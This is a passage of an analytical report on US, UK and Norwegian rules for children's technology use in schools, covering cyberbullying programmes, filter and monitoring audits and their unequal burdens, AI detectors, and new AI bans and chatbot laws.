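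Reviewers disagree about whether schools need targeted programmes for online bullying. Polanin and colleagues concluded that they do, because general anti-violence programmes did not significantly reduce cyberbullying. But the two kinds of programme reduced cyberbullying of others by similar amounts, with effect sizes of 0.20 for targeted programmes and 0.15 for general ones, and chance could easily explain the difference. Their case is stronger for in-person bullying, which targeted programmes reduced with an effect size of 0.26 and general ones hardly reduced at all.

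Programmes that teach bystanders to step in show the opposite pattern. *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying*, a review of 23 studies, reports that the programmes cut pupils' risk of suffering traditional bullying by about 37%, though the true figure could be close to zero. The programmes had no significant effect on whether pupils cyberbullied others. This may be because online bullying often happens where no bystander can step in, or because few of the studies measured it well.

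### Lessons that taught the words

General internet safety lessons have a weaker record than cyberbullying programmes. They spread through American schools before researchers knew much about the risks. *Evaluation of Internet Child Safety Materials Used by ICAC Task Forces* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2012) reports that 47% of young internet users in 2010 said they had attended a safety programme run by law enforcement in the past year, up from 21% in 2005. ICAC task forces investigate internet crimes against children.

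Jones and colleagues examined 31 meta-analyses of prevention education on subjects such as drugs, sex and violence. Successful programmes tended to have a structured curriculum, several lessons that built on each other and chances to practise skills, for example through role-play. The researchers then compared four leading internet safety programmes with these features. None allowed enough time, and only one of the lessons they checked included role-play. Cyberbullying lessons contained, on average, three of the eight messages that research supported.

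Jones and colleagues surveyed 91 law enforcement presenters and found that 86% had given their most recent talk in a single session. The most common advice was to tell an adult about anything uncomfortable and not to share personal information. Jones and colleagues argued that most young people already know that sending a sexual picture is risky and need help acting on that knowledge.

A randomised trial of a more recent curriculum had similar results. Google's free programme Be Internet Awesome has five lessons for children aged about 8 to 12. During the 2018–19 school year, seven American elementary schools taught it and seven did not. Six to twelve weeks after the lessons, pupils who took them had about twice the odds of knowing what a "digital footprint" was, and felt surer about what to do if someone was mean to them online. They were no more likely to protect their privacy or ask a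 parent for help, and no less likely to harass other children.

The trial could have missed small benefits. It had few schools, the two groups differed at the start, and many of the children were too young to be posting online. Two of the comparison schools also taught their own internet safety lessons. But unlike most earlier evaluations of these programmes, it measured behaviour as well as knowledge.

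Weaker evaluations can make almost any programme look successful. In the *'Stay Safe Online, Tell Someone' Evaluation Report* (2021), more than 80% of children answered positively when asked whether they felt safer and more confident. The evaluators asked them straight after the programme, when children are most likely to repeat what they have just heard. Jones and Finkelhor (2022), in *Increasing Youth Safety and Responsible Behavior Online*, write that schools eagerly adopt safety programmes for their appealing content, graphics and games. A school that only needs to show it taught something has little reason to choose more carefully.

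### How E-Rate checks the paper

Schools certify their own compliance with CIPA, and auditors later check some of them. These audits are meant to determine whether a school complied with the FCC's rules (USAC, 2026), so auditors have no reason to ask whether the rules protected anyone.

USAC's *Documentation for Auditors Checklist* (2018) gives examples of the CIPA records a school should have ready. No item covers lessons on online behaviour, so a school that never taught them could still produce every CIPA document on the list.

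Audits catch some failures. USAC's *Common Audit Findings* gives the example of a school or library that certified its compliance without using its filter. In USAC (2020), auditors found a school with an inadequate filter and a policy that left out required topics. Without audits, more schools would probably certify compliance and do nothing.

But audits did not always fix the problems they found. Around 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 64 E-Rate recipients that had been audited more than once in three years. At 36 of them, auditors had reported the same problem in more than one year, according to Kelley Drye's *GAO audit finds USAC audits lacking in controls*, a law firm's summary. These problems could involve any E-Rate rule, not just CIPA. The office also criticised USAC for not using its audit findings to improve its controls.

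USAC's follow-up focuses on money. By September 2025 it had referred to the US Treasury about $12.3 million in unpaid debts from 45 audits (USAC, 2025). Recovering misspent subsidies is a proper job for an auditor, but it doesn't show whether a safety policy worked.

On at least one occasion, auditors did check what pupils had seen, but they applied an impossible standard. According to Funds For Learning, an E-Rate consultancy, they searched filter logs for times when pupils had reached inappropriate pages, then drafted findings that the filter broke the rules because it did not work 100% of the time. They dropped the findings after the consultancy objected. Requiring zero misses would have pushed schools to overblock even more. Logs are more useful for comparing a school's error rates over time than for deciding whether it passes an audit.

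Suppliers respond to what auditors check. Funds For Learning reports that i-SAFE, one of the four safety programmes that Jones and colleagues reviewed, received $300,000 partly to create an "E-rate Certification Compliance Package". Among the named programmes in Polanin and colleagues' review, i-SAFE had the smallest effect on cyberbullying of others. Such rankings are uncertain because some programmes had only one evaluation, but a school could buy certification help from i-SAFE without asking about its effects.

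### Evidence tiers and privacy seals

Since 2015, US federal law has sorted evidence for education programmes into four tiers. This gives schools a reason to ask about results before they buy.

| Tier | What a programme needs |
|---|---|
| 1, strong | At least one well-run randomised trial with a significant positive result |
| 2, moderate | At least one well-run comparison study without random assignment |
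| 3, promising | At least one correlational study that adjusts for differences between pupils |
| 4, demonstrates a rationale | A research-based reason to expect benefits, and continuing efforts to test them |

Schools that spend federal school-improvement grants must choose programmes from the top three tiers of evidence. For many other purposes the fourth tier is enough, and a company can reach it without showing that its product works.

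The top tier requires only one favourable study, and a product can keep its place even if later studies find no effect. A company that measures many outcomes may get a favourable result by chance unless it corrects for the number of tests, as the researchers who studied Peru's laptops did. Wolf and colleagues also found that developers' own studies report larger effects than independent ones.

A product's tier also doesn't show whether pupils in a particular school will use it as the pupils in the trial did. Khan Academy's practice software has good trial evidence, but that evidence does not apply to the AI tutor added later, which pupils in Tennessee seldom used. A district would need to ask which version the researchers tested and how many hours a week pupils used it.

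Privacy certificates are supposed to spare schools from inspecting each supplier. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Illuminate Education, the software supplier that hackers breached in 2021–22, had signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary industry commitment that included reasonable security. The pledge's organisers removed Illuminate in 2022, after the breach. Nobody has compared breach rates at certified and uncertified suppliers, so neither case shows that certificates are useless.

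### The Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, which had abandoned its iPad programme a decade earlier, launched a chatbot called Ed. It was meant to be a personal assistant that would tell pupils and parents about grades, attendance and assignments. The district had agreed to pay a small company, AllHere, up to $6 million over five years, and had already paid about half.

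AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave in June 2024, and the district took the chatbot offline. A former senior engineer at AllHere told reporters that the system had sent pupils' personal information to outside companies that did not need it, contrary to the district's privacy rules. In November federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, alleging that the founder had claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020 when the true figure was around $11,000.

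The district had privacy rules and a board-approved contract, but neither stopped the project from failing. Officials had approved a product that AllHere had not yet built. Audited accounts might have revealed the company's financial problems, and a technical test before launch could have checked the engineer's claims about where Ed sent pupils' data. Even if officials had missed both problems, paying only as the company delivered working features would have limited the loss.

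### AI policies and AI training

Schools' guidance on AI has lagged behind its use. *Hand in Hand*, the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 survey report, found that 85% of teachers had used AI in class during the 2024–25 school year. Only 48% had received any training from their school or district that covered its rules for teachers' use of AI. Of those, 86% found it helpful, though that doesn't show they taught differently afterwards.

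In CoSN's survey in early 2026, 70% of districts said they had an AI training programme for teaching staff. CoSN surveyed technology leaders, who know what training their district offers but are less well placed than the teachers in the Center for Democracy and Technology's earlier survey to know whether it reached them. Some of the difference between the results may be progress since the earlier survey, but a district can also run a programme that many of its teachers never attend.

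Few teachers were prepared for the most serious harms. Only 11% had received guidance on what to do if using AI seemed to be harming a student's well-being, while 29% had learned how to use AI tools effectively. In all, 42% of students said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion. Of the students who talked to AI for personal reasons, 31% did so on a device, tool or software provided by their school.

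Asking teachers what training they want may not fix this. Their top three choices were using AI tools effectively, detecting AI-written work and responding to suspected cheating, whereas students and parents both put the general risks of AI in their top three. Training built around teachers' requests might still leave them unprepared for a pupil in distress.

Schools' responses to sexual deepfakes, fake images that AI can produce from an ordinary photograph, show a similar gap. About one in eight students had heard of one of someone at their school. But only 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on handling such images, and 10% had learned in training whom to tell.

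Some states require school districts to adopt AI policies. A 2024 Tennessee law required them for the 2024–25 school year, and Ohio gave its districts until July 1, 2026. Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) reported in June that state lawmakers and districts were still trying to catch up with AI use in schools. These laws can make school boards discuss AI and give teachers a rule to follow, but no evaluation appears to have checked whether the policies changed what pupils do.

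Some Ohio districts presumably had policies before others, so researchers could still learn something from the state's deadline by comparing how pupils' use of AI changed in each group. This would work only if someone had collected data before the last districts adopted their policies.

### Telling a working rule from a paper one

When a rule is working, someone usually knows how common the harm was before it began. Researchers could show that phone pouches reduced phone use because they had phone-signal data and teachers' reports from earlier years. Schools adopted internet safety policies without a baseline, so even a large improvement would have gone unnoticed.

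It is also a good sign that a check measures practice if a school can have all its documents in order and still do badly. Ofsted's inspectors talked to pupils, so a school with a good written policy and confused pupils could get a poor rating. To test its AI policies, a state could ask a sample of teachers what they would do if a chatbot encouraged a pupil to self-harm. If most could not answer, the policy would not have reached the classroom.

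A rule is more likely to work if it specifies the required activity in enough detail to make a difference. A school can meet a requirement to "educate pupils about online behaviour" with one assembly, but the evidence on cyberbullying favours programmes of five hours or more. Someone also has to act on bad results. Lawrence, Kansas, changed the settings of its monitoring software after a run of false alarms, whereas many E-Rate recipients received the same audit finding year after year.

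Measuring harm costs money, and small districts have few people to do it, but a state does not need to measure every school. If 15% of pupils reported cyberbullying before a new rule and 12% after it, an anonymous survey of about 2,000 pupils each time would usually detect the change. The surveys would need to be larger if the pupils came from only a few schools.

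## Which children bore the costs?

Pupils who depend on a school's devices and network are hurt most by overblocking and monitoring, because they can't switch to a connection of their own. Surveys also suggest that monitoring gets LGBTQ+ pupils and pupils with disabilities into trouble more often than other pupils, though much of that evidence is second-hand. But a rule that applies to everyone can protect children whose parents couldn't arrange the protection themselves.

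### Why one rule costs some pupils more

A blocked page does more harm to pupils who have no other way to reach it. Maya Perez, a high school senior in Fort Worth, Texas, told The Markup that she had to look up sources on abortion access on her phone and type notes into her school computer, which was "really inefficient". A classmate with no phone or data plan could not have done this. An all-day phone ban removes this workaround until pupils get home, where they still need an internet connection.

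Funding conditions affect districts in a similar way. E-Rate pays a larger share of the bill where households are poorer, so on a $100,000 internet bill, refusing the money would cost the richest districts $20,000 and the poorest up to $90,000. *ALA Report Shows Internet Filtering Curtails Free Speech*, an article from the free speech group CBLDF, summarises the library association's 2014 report, which found that some institutions gave up the subsidy to avoid filtering but those in poor areas often couldn't. The report also found that some staff mistakenly believed they would lose all their federal funding unless they filtered as much as possible, and the districts that rely most on the money have the most reason to act on that belief.

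*Lack of Internet Access Hamstrings Homework Efforts* (Klein, 2019) reports a 2019 Common Sense Media survey in which 12% of teachers said most of their pupils lacked the home internet access they needed for homework. In high-poverty schools, 42% of teachers avoided setting homework that needed internet access. These pre-pandemic figures probably overstate the problem now. *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023), another Center for Democracy and Technology survey, found that 85% of teachers expected their school to provide a device for every pupil in the coming year. But pupils with a school laptop still need an internet connection at home to do online homework there.

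A school's restrictions can also apply at home on the laptops it provides. In Albuquerque, the filter on take-home laptops stopped an eighth grader from searching for "suicide prevention" and a third grader from searching for "latina", according to downes.ca's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine*. A child with only the school's laptop could not repeat the search on a family computer.

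### How strong is the evidence of a poverty gap?

The most direct evidence comes from *Off Task*, which surveyed 1,005 American teachers online in the summer of 2023. It compared Title I schools, which receive federal funding for having many children from low-income families, with other schools. The 12-point gap between the two groups on filtering is about twice the margin of error for groups of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

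| What teachers reported in 2023 | High-poverty schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering can make assignments hard to complete | 62% | 50% |
| The school asked for their views on what to filter | 65% | 44% |
| They had substantive training on monitoring software | 76% | 57% |
| They knew of a pupil whom monitoring had outed | 18% | 4% |
| They knew of a pupil whom the police had contacted because of monitoring | 42% | 34% |

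Teachers in high-poverty schools gave higher figures on every question, including the two about training and consultation. Their schools may use more of this technology, which would bring both more training and more trouble. Some respondents may also tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, which would inflate every figure. The filtering question was about whether filters can get in the way, not how often pupils failed to finish assignments. A state could settle whether filtering hinders pupils more in poorer schools by comparing block records and unfinished homework in richer and poorer schools.

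### Who gets monitored

Children whose families buy them a laptop avoid much of their school's monitoring. In 2021, 71% of teachers said their school used monitoring software on school-issued devices, while 16% said it did so on pupils' own devices, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). Among teachers whose schools used monitoring, the figures were 90% and 29% in the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 survey, which Defend Youth Rights has republished.

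Pupils of colour and pupils from poorer families are more likely to rely on a school device at home, according to LAist's *AI, Other Education Technology Can Infringe On Rights Of Students, Report Warns*. Elizabeth Laird, who worked on the surveys, told reporters that other pupils can "essentially opt out of some of this tracking".

School software may reach phones that students own. In 2023, 70% of students at monitored schools said they had charged their phone from a school device, and about half of those said software then began copying content from the phone. Some may have misread an ordinary on-screen prompt, and their answers don't show that anyone at the school saw the content.

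### Documented cases

The school district in Vancouver, Washington, mistakenly released records of what pupils had written on school systems. According to The Independent, this writing potentially revealed to school officials that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to their family.

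Other cases concern punishment, the police or involuntary hospitalisation. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a dispute over a school's punishment of a student for an email draft written off campus. A ninth grader's mother told the Center for Democracy and Technology that police questioned her son for an hour before anyone told her about the alert. According to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office* (2025), critics say involuntary hospitalisations like those in Polk County, Florida, can traumatise students.

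Cases like these show that the harm happens, but not that it happens more to one group than another. Showing that would take data on alerts and their consequences by income, race and disability, and families may struggle to get even basic records. In Lawrence, Kansas, current and former students are suing the school district over its monitoring. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for breaking the state's open records law. Few families could afford to risk that much without knowing whether they would get it back.

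### What the surveys add

In the 2023 survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ students at monitored schools said the software had outed them or someone they knew, compared with 19% of all students. The share who were outed themselves could be much lower, because many students can report the same incident. If 300 pupils at a school hear about one case, all 300 can truthfully answer yes. LGBTQ+ students probably also have more LGBTQ+ friends and so hear of more cases, which could explain some of the gap. The same caution applies to discipline, where 65% of LGBTQ+ students and 56% of others knew of someone whom monitoring had got into trouble.

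Pupils may fear an incident even if none has occurred. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of 529 young adults, parents, teachers and administrators. Respondents who were not heterosexual, and those from racial and ethnic minorities, saw more risk than others did in schools monitoring pupils' social media. The difference by sexual orientation was about 0.3 standard deviations. This is evidence of distrust, and pupils who distrust the adults reading their messages may be less willing to ask them for help.

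A pupil whose disability makes confrontation hard to handle may get into trouble for reacting badly after an alert, even if the message that triggered it was harmless. In the 2024 survey by Laird and colleagues, 33% of students with a formal disability support plan reported trouble of this kind, compared with 27% of students without one, a gap close to what chance could produce. The gap was larger among teachers surveyed a year earlier, when 44% of special education teachers and 32% of others said they knew of such a case.

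The students' figures may be unreliable. In the 2025 survey, 38% of the students who answered the question (394 of 1,026) said they had a disability plan, far more than the share of American pupils who officially have one. Some may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. In 2023, students who reported a plan were much more likely to say that their school had asked for their views on technology (58% against 22%) and that they used workarounds (55% against 29%). Careless answers could also produce this pattern. School discipline records, which list pupils' actual plans, would be better evidence.

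Immigrant families face a rarer but more serious risk, because a single contact with immigration enforcement could lead to deportation for a family without legal status. In 2025, roughly 6% to 7% of students and teachers at monitored schools said immigration enforcement had contacted a pupil because of something the software detected. Careless answers can greatly inflate a figure this small, so the true number could be much lower.

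### Accusations of cheating with AI

Schools now also use AI detectors, software that estimates whether a pupil or a chatbot wrote an essay. In the 2025 survey, 43% of teachers regularly used them. In 2024, one student in five said they or someone they knew had been accused of cheating with AI, in a case where the school could not prove the accusation or it later turned out to be wrong. Among teachers, 13% knew of such a case. Teachers did not report a significant increase the following year, even though detectors had become more common.

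Pupils who rely on school devices may be more likely to be caught using AI than pupils who use it in the same way on a family computer. In 2023, half of teachers said that students who used school-issued devices were more likely to get into trouble for using AI. A year later, 37% said their school or district used monitoring software to look for AI cheating.

Pupils writing in a second language face a different risk, because a detector might mistake their plainer, more predictable sentences for a machine's. The surveys can't show whether this happens, because they did not break down accusations by the language pupils speak at home. To find out, a researcher would need to run a detector on essays known to be the work of fluent and second-language pupils, and compare its error rates for the two groups.

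A detector can have a low average error rate and still wrongly accuse some groups of pupils more often than others. Suppose a school checks 1,000 honest essays, 800 by fluent writers and 200 by pupils still learning English. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the first group and 5% of the second, it produces eight false accusations against fluent writers and ten against the learners. Its overall error rate is 1.8%, but the learners, who wrote a fifth of the essays, receive more than half of the false accusations. A school should therefore ask a detector's supplier for error rates for each group. Equal rates would remove this objection, though pupils with limited English might still find it harder to defend themselves.

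A teacher can also compare a flagged essay with the pupil's earlier work, which would show that a second-language writer has always written that way. In 2024 only 30% of teachers had received guidance on doing this.

### The case for uniform rules

Without a mandate, a child's protection depends on what their parents can buy, understand and supervise. A parent with a flexible job can check a child's screen after school, pay for a filter and change the privacy settings. A parent who works evenings may not have time, and one who reads little English may not understand the settings. A school filter gives the children of all three the same protection during the school day, and their parents don't have to do anything.

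Monitoring might have the same effect. A family with money and good insurance may notice a child's distress and find a therapist, while a poorer child may get help only if the school notices. On this view, pupils who use school devices at home have an extra adult looking out for them. This argument would be strong if trials found that the software reduces suicide.

The best evidence that uniform rules can narrow gaps comes from phone bans, which helped the lowest achievers most in England and girls from poorer families most in Norway. But American pupils who were behind gained no more from phone pouches than their classmates did. The extra suspensions in Florida also show that a uniform rule can lead to unequal penalties.

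E-Rate's value to poor schools is a reason to keep the subsidy but not to require wide filters, because Congress could narrow what schools must block in return. Supporters of CIPA could argue that poor schools get the most from E-Rate, so the filter is a small burden in exchange for a subsidised connection. Techdirt, a technology site critical of the current regulator, warns that cutting the programme would leave rural schools with expensive broadband or none.

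Whether a uniform rule narrows gaps between rich and poor children depends largely on whether richer families can avoid its burdens. Making every teenager's account private by default burdens a poor child no more than a rich one. But when a school filter blocks a homework source, children with internet at home lose very little because they can look it up there, so the burden falls mostly on children without it, however fairly the school applies the filter.

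### AI bans and the tools at home

New York's moratorium on student-facing generative AI through 8th grade treats every pupil alike at school, but it doesn't cover the chatbots they can use at home, where families already differ. In the 2025 survey, 81% of parents with household incomes of $100,000 or more said their child had used AI, compared with 58% of those with incomes under $50,000. The gap is too large to be chance, but some of it may be underreporting by poorer parents, who were less likely to use AI themselves (62% against 82%) and so may have been less likely to notice when their children did.

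Critics of a ban could argue that it widens this gap. Pupils whose parents pay for a good AI tutor and sit beside them while they use it would keep that help, while pupils who would have had guided use only at school would get none. Pupils with disabilities who use AI to read or write may lose more than their classmates, and a ban would need an exemption for them.

This argument assumes that the pupils using AI at home are learning from it, which the GPT-4 experiment with high school students gives reason to doubt. If home use mostly means having a chatbot do the homework, poorer pupils lose little from a school ban, and richer pupils may be the ones who fall behind. Allowing AI in class doesn't guarantee equality either, since the strongest pupils gained most from the shared tutor in Sierra Leone.

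The clearest unfairness is in marks. If a teacher grades essays written at home, pupils with a better chatbot and a parent to guide them can hand in better work even if they haven't learned more. A school that bans AI can reduce this advantage by grading more in-class writing, and would then rely less on AI detectors.

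## Which older mandates do today's rules on AI for children resemble?

Most of the 2025 and 2026 rules on children's AI use resemble older rules for other technologies. New York and Los Angeles forbid AI in school much as districts forbid phones and block websites. California regulates chatbot companies much as Congress regulates websites that collect children's data. The results of the older rules suggest where each new rule is likely to work or fail, but they can't show how AI affects children.

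| Rule | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Closest older mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City moratorium | Schools and their software suppliers | The city turns off AI features or drops the product | Phone bans, carried out with web filters |
| Los Angeles moratorium | All pupils on district devices | The district blocks AI on its devices | CIPA filtering |
| Norway's limits by age | Schools and teachers | Mostly teachers | Phone rules that teachers enforce |
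| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbot companies | Lawsuits by people the company harmed | COPPA |
| GUARD Act (a federal bill) | Chatbot companies | Fines | COPPA's age limit, with real age checks |
| England's product safety standards | Companies that supply AI to schools | No penalty of their own | The design code, checked like a privacy seal |
| Google's terms for schools | Districts that use Google accounts | Loss of Google Search | CIPA's funding condition |

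Google's terms are a company's decision, not a mandate, but the table includes them because they put districts in much the same position as a condition on public money would.

### Bans in New York, Los Angeles and Norway

New York City's moratorium runs for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 children, from the city's classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade. New York City Public Schools bans companion chatbots in every grade. It exempts assistive technology that a pupil's disability plan requires, and lets pupils with disabilities and those learning English keep other tools they need. High school pupils may use AI in career courses under a teacher's supervision, and up to 50,000 of them may join one of five pilots.

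*New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that the city will turn off the generative AI features of roughly 38 other products on school-issued devices, and will drop any product whose AI features it can't separate from the rest. The products include Amira Learning, an AI reading tool, and software from the publisher HMH.

The moratorium is therefore formally a ban but works more like a web filter. If it follows the phone bans, AI use at school will fall sharply and test scores will hardly move. If it follows the filters, the city will also lose some useful software, because "student-facing generative AI" is a broad category, like the "sexuality" label that Camdenton blocked. It covers both a tutor that listens to a child read and a chatbot that writes the child's essay. Dropping a whole product to remove one feature would be overblocking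 even by the city's own standard, and maths practice software is one of the few classroom technologies with a good record in trials.

The city has avoided some of the older mistakes. It wrote exemptions into the policy from the start, whereas many districts with filters left pupils to ask for exceptions one site at a time. It also forbids schools to accept free software from suppliers that would otherwise cost money, which closes the route Edmodo used to reach classrooms. But when it announced the policy, the city had not said which products would lose features, and Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, complained that parents "got a policy handed to them after the fact".

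The high school pilots limit pupils to 20 minutes a week on Edia, a maths tool, and 15 on Quill, which supports reading and writing. The Edia limit adds up to 12 hours over a 36-week school year. Google's researchers in Sierra Leone asked for the same amount in eight weeks, and Oreopoulos recommended at least an hour of practice a week for Khan Academy. New York's limits are reasonable as a precaution, but they make a large gain unlikely. If the pilots show no effect, that will be weak evidence of what the tools could do with more time.

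Los Angeles went further on the same day, September 2. Its one-year moratorium covers all of its estimated 378,000 pupils, according to *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026). Like CIPA, the rule applies only to district-owned devices, so a pupil can still open a chatbot on a phone or a family computer. A rule for every grade is easier to explain and enforce than New York's, but it takes supervised practice away from the pupils most likely to use AI at work soon.

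Norway's government set age-based limits on pupils' use of AI that took effect nationwide in late August 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Imposes Near Ban on AI in Elementary School* (2026) reports that pupils aged 6 to 13 should, as a general rule, not use AI. Those aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and those aged 17 to 19 should learn to use it appropriately. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the aim was to stop young children from skipping steps in learning to read, write and do maths.

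Phrases like "general rule" and "cautiously" leave much to teachers' judgment, so the closest precedent is a phone policy that each teacher enforces. This discretion seems to matter, since the gains Abrahamsson found in Norway were largest in schools that barred phones or collected them. If scores recover, it will be hard to tell whether the AI limits were the reason, because Norway also banned smartphones in schools in 2024 and plans to pay for more printed books and keep children off social media until they are 16.

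### Rules that keep changing

New York and Los Angeles had both already reversed bans on ChatGPT. New York blocked it on school networks soon after its release in late 2022, then lifted the block and set up an AI policy office. In March 2026 the city published a draft that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. Almost all pupil use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Hendrix and colleagues report that teachers objected because pupils would come from a class that allowed chatbots to one that didn't. Schools that let each teacher decide about phones have the same problem. Los Angeles also launched its own chatbot but soon shut it down.

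Frequent policy reversals make evaluation harder. Florida's phone ban raised suspensions in its first year, and test scores improved mainly in the second. A district that dropped the ban after one year would have recorded most of the rise in suspensions and little of the improvement in scores.

Smaller districts have set narrower limits. Katy, the Texas district where Cameron Samuels fought the web filter, restricts generative AI through 6th grade, and Haddonfield in New Jersey bars it through 2nd grade. About 35 states have issued AI guidance or policies, but most of these promote AI literacy and let teachers decide what pupils may use. Such guidance has the weakest record of any policy instrument, unless the state checks whether it reaches classrooms.

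Some lawmakers have instead regulated how schools use AI on pupils. Utah passed a law in 2026 that bans schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about learning. The European Union's AI Act similarly covers software that grades pupils but not software that does their homework (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). New York's rules for staff go beyond grading and forbid using AI to monitor behaviour, which seems to rule out monitoring software that uses machine learning to flag pupils.

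### Laws for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is a product rule. It requires companies to keep companion chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with children and to direct users to crisis services (Curry, 2025, *California Enacts First-in-the-Nation Law to Shield Children from AI Chatbots*). The chatbots must also remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

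The reminder is required only for users the company knows are minors. COPPA has a similar gap, which let many children join Facebook under a false age, often with a parent's help. A 12-year-old who tells a chatbot company they are 25 will probably get no reminders.

The reminder may not help even a child who sees it. Someone can know that a chatbot is software and still depend on it, so the notice addresses deception more than attachment. The duty to respond to talk of suicide is stronger, because it changes the product's behaviour at the moment of danger and doesn't rely on the child to read or remember anything.

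COPPA leaves enforcement to regulators, who can take years to act, whereas SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. Recovering legal fees matters because few of the families affected by school filters could afford a lawsuit. But a family still has to learn what the chatbot told their child and link the harm to a violation.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would close the gap on age. As introduced, it would make chatbot companies verify every user's age and ban AI companions for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $100,000. COPPA lets a parent consent on a child's behalf, but this bill would not, so it would meet more resistance from families who think their 16-year-old can handle a chatbot. Every adult who uses a chatbot would also have to prove their age, and British experience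 suggests that many children would get round the checks.

Some state chatbot laws exempt educational tools. The reasoning is sensible, since a maths tutor is not a companion and a company might withdraw it to avoid the legal risk. But some students already talk to AI for personal reasons on school devices or software. An exemption based on how a company describes its product could cover a homework helper that a lonely pupil uses as a friend. The FTC left a similar gap when it kept school technology out of its COPPA revision. A narrower exemption could depend on what the product does, such as whether it remembers personal disclosures or starts conversations about feelings.

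Britain's Online Safety Act covers generative AI services only if they search live websites or let users share content with each other. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Like Britain's design code, the Act sets rules for products and has a regulator to enforce them. But the duties on illegal content would not cover much of what worries parents about companion chatbots, such as a child's growing dependence on one, because it is legal.

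### England's standards for AI in schools

England has the most detailed rules for AI products in schools. The Department for Education first published its standards in January 2025, and its *Generative AI* (2026) adds standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Most of the standards concern products that pupils use directly.

The cognitive standards are meant to stop a chatbot from doing a pupil's work. By default, a product should give hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also record when pupils ask it to do the thinking for them and report this to teachers. The GPT-4 experiment with high school students supports this design, since only the version without such limits lowered later exam scores. But Khanmigo also gives hints, and pupils in Tennessee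 seldom used it, so a product could meet every cognitive standard and add nothing to learning.

The emotional standards are stricter than California's law. Products should avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", except in role-play with a clear teaching purpose. They should not ask pupils about personal matters, and should end a session at a time limit that only a teacher or administrator can lift. These are defaults, like the most useful changes under Britain's design code, so they don't depend on parents.

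The filtering standards also improve on older filters. Unlike a school's network filter, AI products are expected by the department to keep their full protection on any device as long as the pupil uses a school account. Products should also explain each block in language suited to the pupil's age. Still, the standards set no acceptable error rate for overblocking or underblocking, so a cautious supplier has the same reason as an American technology officer to block too much.

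Protecting pupils on any device also means monitoring them there. Products should log pupils' prompts, alert staff to attempts to reach harmful material, and look for signs of distress, such as mentions of depression, more use at night and repeated refusal to end a session. A pupil could be flagged for writing an essay about depression or revising late before an exam. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of pupils each week in a school of 1,000, the safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, would receive about 20 false alerts a week, or 760 over a 38-week school year.

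This is activity monitoring software inside a tutor, and the department adopted it without any trial showing that such alerts prevent harm. The department did add some safeguards that the American products often lack. The school must enter the safeguarding lead's contact details before the product will run, so alerts should go to someone trained to handle them. Teachers should see how much a pupil discloses but not the content.

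Enforcement is the weakest part of the standards. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that these were safeguards developers "must meet", according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026), but the department's text mostly uses "should" and "we expect". It lists data protection, equality and online safety laws that following the standards might help suppliers obey. Regulators can enforce those laws, but the standards name no inspector and set no penalty.

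Suppliers can therefore assess themselves. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers to about 2,300 schools, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop the standards. Their involvement may well have made the standards more practical, and nothing suggests that the table is wrong. But schools have no independent check on it, and TRUSTe and the Student Privacy Pledge show that a promise can be unreliable when nobody tests it. The department could check suppliers' declarations by hiring testers to pose as pupils and try a sample of products each year.

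### Google's condition on Search

New York and Los Angeles can decide which AI products to buy, but both depend on companies that add AI to products their schools already use. About 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Google Classroom, and many students work on Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's software.

The dispute began before the new bans. In June 2026 Google announced that it would make its Gemini chatbot available to all students, according to Education Week, and in August it switched Gemini on for many school accounts. Google argued that the announcement had given schools time to prepare and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But schools that did nothing got the chatbot, which was the wrong default for districts that had not yet decided whether to use it.

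Administrators had even less control over Google Search, which shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results. Pupils whose school had turned off the Search service could still see AI Overviews, much as they would when signed out, according to Google's administrator help page *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that rates these search features an unacceptable risk, complained in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that no parent, pupil or administrator could turn them off.

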